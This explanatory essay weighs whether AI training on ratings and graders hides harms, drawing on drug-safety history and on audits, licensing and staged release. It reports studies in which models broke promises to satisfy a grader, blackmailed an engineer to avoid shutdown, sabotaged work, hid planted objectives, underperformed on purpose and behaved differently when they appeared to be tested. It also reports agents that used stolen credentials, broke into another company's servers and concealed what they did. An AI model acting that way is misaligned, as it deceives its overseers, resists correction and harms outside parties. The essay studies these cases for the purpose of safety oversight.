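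Ordinary tests can't answer this question. If the grader rewards honesty and the developers want honesty, a model that follows the developers' wishes behaves exactly like one that follows only the grader. The researchers therefore had to make the grader's and developers' preferences conflict, which they did by training two copies of the same model on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

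Researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training, on a task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
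| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the rates matters more than the rates themselves, because the documents may have reminded the models to be honest. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. On coding tasks, the models also tended to side with the grader more as training continued, but the strength of this trend varied by task. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the results don't show how often the public version of o3 would behave this way.

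Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a fault Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged work to achieve a goal. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that most of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which didn't cover how a model should behave when it can use software tools to act on its own.

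The first attempt was to train a model on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests, in which the AI always behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the model that Anthropic used to predict preferences in RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was bad at distinguishing right from wrong in this situation.

Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better, cutting misbehaviour to about 3%, or about 1% with a larger set. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so it mainly made the tests less useful for finding the problem.

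The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These examples were quite unlike the tests, in which the AI itself had to decide what to do. They produced a similar improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate assessment. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

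### Faults that training removed

Other evidence supports Ngo's view that training on ratings also fixes real problems. In the replication by Chandna and colleagues, training against a reward model built from ordinary human preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. OpenAI's main reward signal restrained sycophancy before the company weakened that signal. In Anthropic's experiments, the improvements from better safety training lasted through later reinforcement learning, and misbehaviour fell somewhat further.

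Training without ratings has also reduced faults. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Anthropic's written principles and on stories in which AIs behaved well.

The people in Cheng's experiments on flattery could see that the AI agreed with them, and they liked it, but they missed the effect on their own judgement. For developers who train on ratings, an obvious quality with a hidden harm may be a bigger danger than a hidden message, because raters can reward the quality directly.

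### Which kind of miss each case shows

The three kinds of miss in other products also appear in AI training, sometimes together.

| Case | What supplied the score | Kind of miss | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic hand | People watching clips | Defeated test | Inspection by the researchers |
| Wen and colleagues | Imitations of human judgement | Failed stand-in for the questions, defeated test for the programs | Answer keys and fuller tests |
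| GPT-4o | Users' thumbs and other signals | Approval as a failed stand-in; sycophancy omitted from release tests | Use by the public |
| Cheng and colleagues | People's ratings, with no training | Failed stand-in | Measures of judgement and intentions |
| Højmark and colleagues | Automated grader | Defeated test | Changing the model's beliefs about the grader |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Automated tests | Omitted harm, then a failed stand-in | Separate audits |

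Some of these labels are debatable. For example, a model that follows its grader might be defeating a test of honesty, or it might have learned a poor substitute for honesty. The remedy depends on which is true. OpenAI could add a missing test for sycophancy, but Anthropic found that training on more cases like those in an existing test left much of the problem in place.

Only the robotic hand and GPT-4o went wrong in training that used people's reactions, and for GPT-4o those reactions were one of several signals. Wen's team trained on imitations of human judgement and used people only to evaluate the results. The evidence that models adapt to whatever developers score is therefore stronger than the evidence about human ratings in particular.

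### What would show a harm that nobody had caught

In every case in the table, someone had a second way to check the model. Wen's team had the right answers, and Anthropic could run separate audits. These cases show that training can favour harms that one set of ratings misses, but not how many harms go undetected by every measure people have tried.

An experiment could at most reveal a harm that every earlier check had missed. It could not show a harm that no measurement can detect, because finding the harm would require measuring it. Researchers could train three versions of an assistant, with light, moderate and heavy tuning to human ratings. Before anyone used them, raters and outside experts would examine all three and list every harm they expected. The researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to the versions and follow their health, finances, work and friendships for a year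 or more. If the more heavily tuned versions did more damage of a kind that nobody had listed, that would be strong evidence for Wentworth's view.

Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose 10% of people fall out with a close friend each year, and the heavily tuned assistant raises this to 11%. Researchers would need about 14,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But they wouldn't know in advance to look at friendships. If they checked 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual standard of evidence, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the assistant were harmless. A standard strict enough to allow for this would require about 28,000 people in each group.

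The volunteers would also have to keep using the version they were given and avoid other assistants. At the pace of GPT-4o's first year, a company would release about five major updates before the study ended, so the results would apply to a product that few people still used. The experiment could also miss harms that spread from users to everyone else, as the damage from CFCs did.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many faults they have missed. Suppose two teams inspect the same model independently. One finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 faults on both lists. The second team found half of the faults on the first team's list, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about 5 undiscovered. But this calculation assumes that every fault has a similar chance of being found. A fault that neither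 team can perceive cannot appear on either list, so the estimate leaves it out.

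## Whether a trained model is enough like a product

Lessons from milk, sleeping pills and petrol apply to AI only if a trained model resembles these products in the ways that matter. Scholars have had a similar debate about comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while people use AI throughout the economy. They add that experts disagree about the risks of AI and that it is developing quickly and unpredictably. These objections would also apply to comparing AI with heparin.

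Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ. After the Second World War, the Baruch Plan proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. By one account, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Rivals might likewise distrust an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead, whether or not AI resembles nuclear technology. But this defence supports broad warnings better than particular safeguards. A trial on 1,500 people, for example, may be useful only because of some feature of drugs that AI lacks.

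### What makes a model easier to check

A model is a computer file, so researchers can copy it, test the copy and start again with an identical one, whereas a drug trial can't return patients to their state before the first dose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for hidden faults in 56 models. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or more than 11,600 attempts in all.

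Repetition helps with faults that a search finds only occasionally. One model's responses were sceptical of AI regulation whenever they discussed specific laws, and an agent that could only chat with the model found this in 1 of 16 attempts. At that rate, 47 attempts would give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. But the agent made ten guesses per attempt, and the researchers, who knew the answer, counted an attempt as successful if any guess was right. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have 470 guesses to sort through, and only about three of the 47 attempts would include the right one.

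Researchers can also look inside a model. Unlike chemists studying heparin, they can read the whole structure, but they mostly don't know what the numbers in it mean. Using a tool that sorts a model's internal activity into recognisable topics, the agent found the bias against regulation in 8 attempts out of 16. It did better with a tool for trying many varied prompts, finding the bias in 15 out of 16. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools for looking inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

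Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives staff another way to spot trouble, but this may not last. After OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

A company can withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did when it replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. It can do this only while the model runs on its own computers. Anyone can download Llama 3.3, which Sheshadri and colleagues adapted for their main tests, and its maker can't recall the copies.

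Withdrawal also doesn't help if the harm comes before release, and an AI model, unlike an untested tablet stored in a laboratory, can do harm at that stage. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

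### What makes a model harder to check

A person who puffed on a low-tar cigarette the way the testing machine did would have taken in as little tar as the machine recorded. A model, however, can behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely noticed the difference.

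The researchers had planted that fault, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could see only a model's answers failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Højmark's experiments with o3 suggest that ordinary training can push a model in this direction by teaching it to follow its grader. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, running more tests of the same kind doesn't lower the true upper limit on harm.

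Hospitals use heparin for a few known purposes, but people ask an AI assistant about anything, so what auditors find depends on which situations they try. Petri, an automated auditing tool, acts out scenarios from a list, and the standard list focuses fairly narrowly, largely on chances to commit serious sabotage. Agents that could read Petri's results succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to identify models that deferred to mistaken users, while agents that only chatted with the models succeeded in 17. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, the agents with Petri's results succeeded in only 37 attempts, while those that only chatted succeeded in 60. Agents that read the results questioned the models themselves only about a third as often, and many of their questions followed up leads from those results.

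The number of users matters as well. If a developer runs 300,000 test conversations and sees no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had one such conversation a week, that rate would mean 5,000 cases a week. To lower that upper limit to one case a week, the developer would need 1.5 billion test conversations without serious harm. Wide use can also speed up discovery, because 5,000 cases in the first week would be hard to overlook if the harm were as distinctive as missing limbs.

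Finally, a model may change the judgement of the people who rate it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery affected how people judged a quarrel with a friend. Smooth smoke misled people about cigarettes, but it didn't affect judgements like that. If developers train the next version on ratings from people the last version influenced, the test changes along with the product. The experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show how far this would go.

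The advantages mostly help developers find or remove faults that somebody already suspects, while the disadvantages matter most for faults nobody has thought of, where the older safeguards were also weakest.

### Planting faults to test the auditors

AI researchers have tried positive controls. In one respect they have gone further than the doctors who included lead workers in the 1926 petrol study, because they can create the problem they want to detect. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective that involved exploiting its scoring system, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it. With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

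People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 faults, including flattery, invented citations and a slight preference for Russia's interests. They did this for each fault in two ways, by training models on examples of the behaviour or on documents describing it, and then used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing.

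| Help the agent had besides chatting | Attempts that found the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Petri's results | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |

The honesty adjustment made models report faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. Without models whose faults they already knew, the researchers might have believed these false reports. The 1926 study also used known cases to show that its muscle test was useless.

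These rates also give some idea of how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden fault. Suppose one new model in five has a fault like these. If an audit finds 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 9.5%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, so a clean result would lower the chance only to about 16%. The assumption of no false alarms is generous. The experiment can't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model, because every model in AuditBench had a planted fault.

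Planted faults can reveal that a test is too weak, or that a model can defeat it. They reveal much less about harms the test omits, because researchers can plant only faults they have thought of. Accidental faults may also be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas an accidental one might be more spread out. A positive control, a substance already known to cause harm, would have had a similar weakness in rat tests of thalidomide.

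### Bringing in outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the safety claims of leading AI companies, using confidential information about their models, staff and decisions. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social effects such as addiction to AI. It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Some contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain business from the plan.

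Kroll and colleagues count audits that concentrate on the model among the "risk-reduction rituals" that companies perform without checking whether the rituals make anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, and propose to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it and people's use of it change. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

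Companies have tried outside investigation, at least after something has gone wrong. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

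OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three employees it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company also described a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or disclose specific reasons.

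The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which he describes as his job. Wang says the company told her it was for accessing an executive's email. She says she was given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

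In early October, outsiders had little more than each side's account. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation. If so, staff had to judge for themselves what they could tell an auditor, which is risky for them and for the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms for audits, mainly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Such terms could also settle what employees may share. The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep the public promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The company says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

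Outside auditors are most useful when a company has tuned a model to its own tests or would rather not act on a result. They can use different measures, and they have less reason to explain away a bad finding. They may still overlook the same harms as the company, especially if they have similar training and tools.

### Requiring approval before release

*Certified Safe* goes further and proposes that a company should need a government's permission to release a very capable model. It bases the procedure on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The company would also need permission before training any model that required more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator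 would check the results. A model that passed would get a document stating how the company could use it and what precautions the company had to keep taking.

The proposal lists several obstacles. A company might use an unapproved model internally without selling it. Regulators would need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them. The amount of computation may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and the approval process could slow innovation.

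The missing list is probably the most serious of these problems. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but aviation's rules come from decades of crashes. Kroll and colleagues cite an industry saying that "checklists are written in blood". A regulator writing the first list for AI would have much less experience to draw on and might leave out a harm, as early drug testers left out birth defects. Companies would also tune their models to whatever the list contained.

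Timing is another difficulty. The 1962 drug law gave the FDA 180 days to review an application. GPT-4o had five major updates in a year, so at that pace two more would have been ready before a review of the first ended. If updates needed no approval, the review would have missed the one that made the model's flattery much worse.

Approval would help most when nobody has run a necessary test, as with Elixir Sulfanilamide. It also makes the company produce the evidence, as Frances Kelsey required of the company applying to sell thalidomide in America. But Kelsey could point to a specific gap, the missing evidence about early pregnancy. A regulator would find it harder to say which gaps matter for a product that people use for many purposes.

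### Releasing a model in stages

Utah is trying a gradual release of medical AI. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI prescribes from a short list of topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

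If none of the first 100 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. If none of the first 500 does, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, and the low stakes are a good reason to start with acne. The reviews are also a stand-in for patient outcomes, because a physician can judge whether a prescription looks sensible but needs follow-up to learn whether the patient's skin improved or reacted badly.

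The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and states that the pilot is not an endorsement by the state. Nolla must have a plan to monitor risks, including those not yet identified. The company's terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This gives it a financial reason to care about injuries, although a patient would first have to connect the injury with the treatment.

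An earlier pilot in Utah shows how much the stages depend on judgement. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random. Suppose 1 renewal in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake that any physician would recognise. The pilot would need about 30,000 renewals, around 30 of them dangerous, for the random checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one such mistake.

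Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that pilot in an April letter. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The acne pilot began less than six months later.

Staged release limits how many people a mistake can reach, and it can expose harms the tests left out if those harms are quick and noticeable. It does little about slow or common harms, because the release usually reaches its last stage before they appear.

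### Reporting incidents

Drug regulators rely on reports from doctors and patients to find what trials missed. AI incidents can be harder to reconstruct because an agent may try to conceal evidence, which a drug such as contaminated heparin can't do. NPR reports that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. A reporting system for AI agents therefore needs records that the agents can't alter.

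OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led to an outside investigation and a public report within about two months. Utah's agreement with Nolla requires Nolla to give the state data for evaluation. In both cases, much of the information comes from the company itself, which has reasons to present it favourably.

A report of harm also has to persuade someone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 killed and injured several hospital patients. Kroll and colleagues write that operators and regulators were so confident in the machine's design that they repeatedly discounted the incidents.

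Of these safeguards, incident reporting has the best chance of revealing a harm that the tests left out, because people can report harms they didn't expect. But somebody must notice the harm and connect it with the AI. A company whose servers have been broken into will look for the cause, while someone who loses a friend after an assistant praised their side of a quarrel may never think of the assistant.
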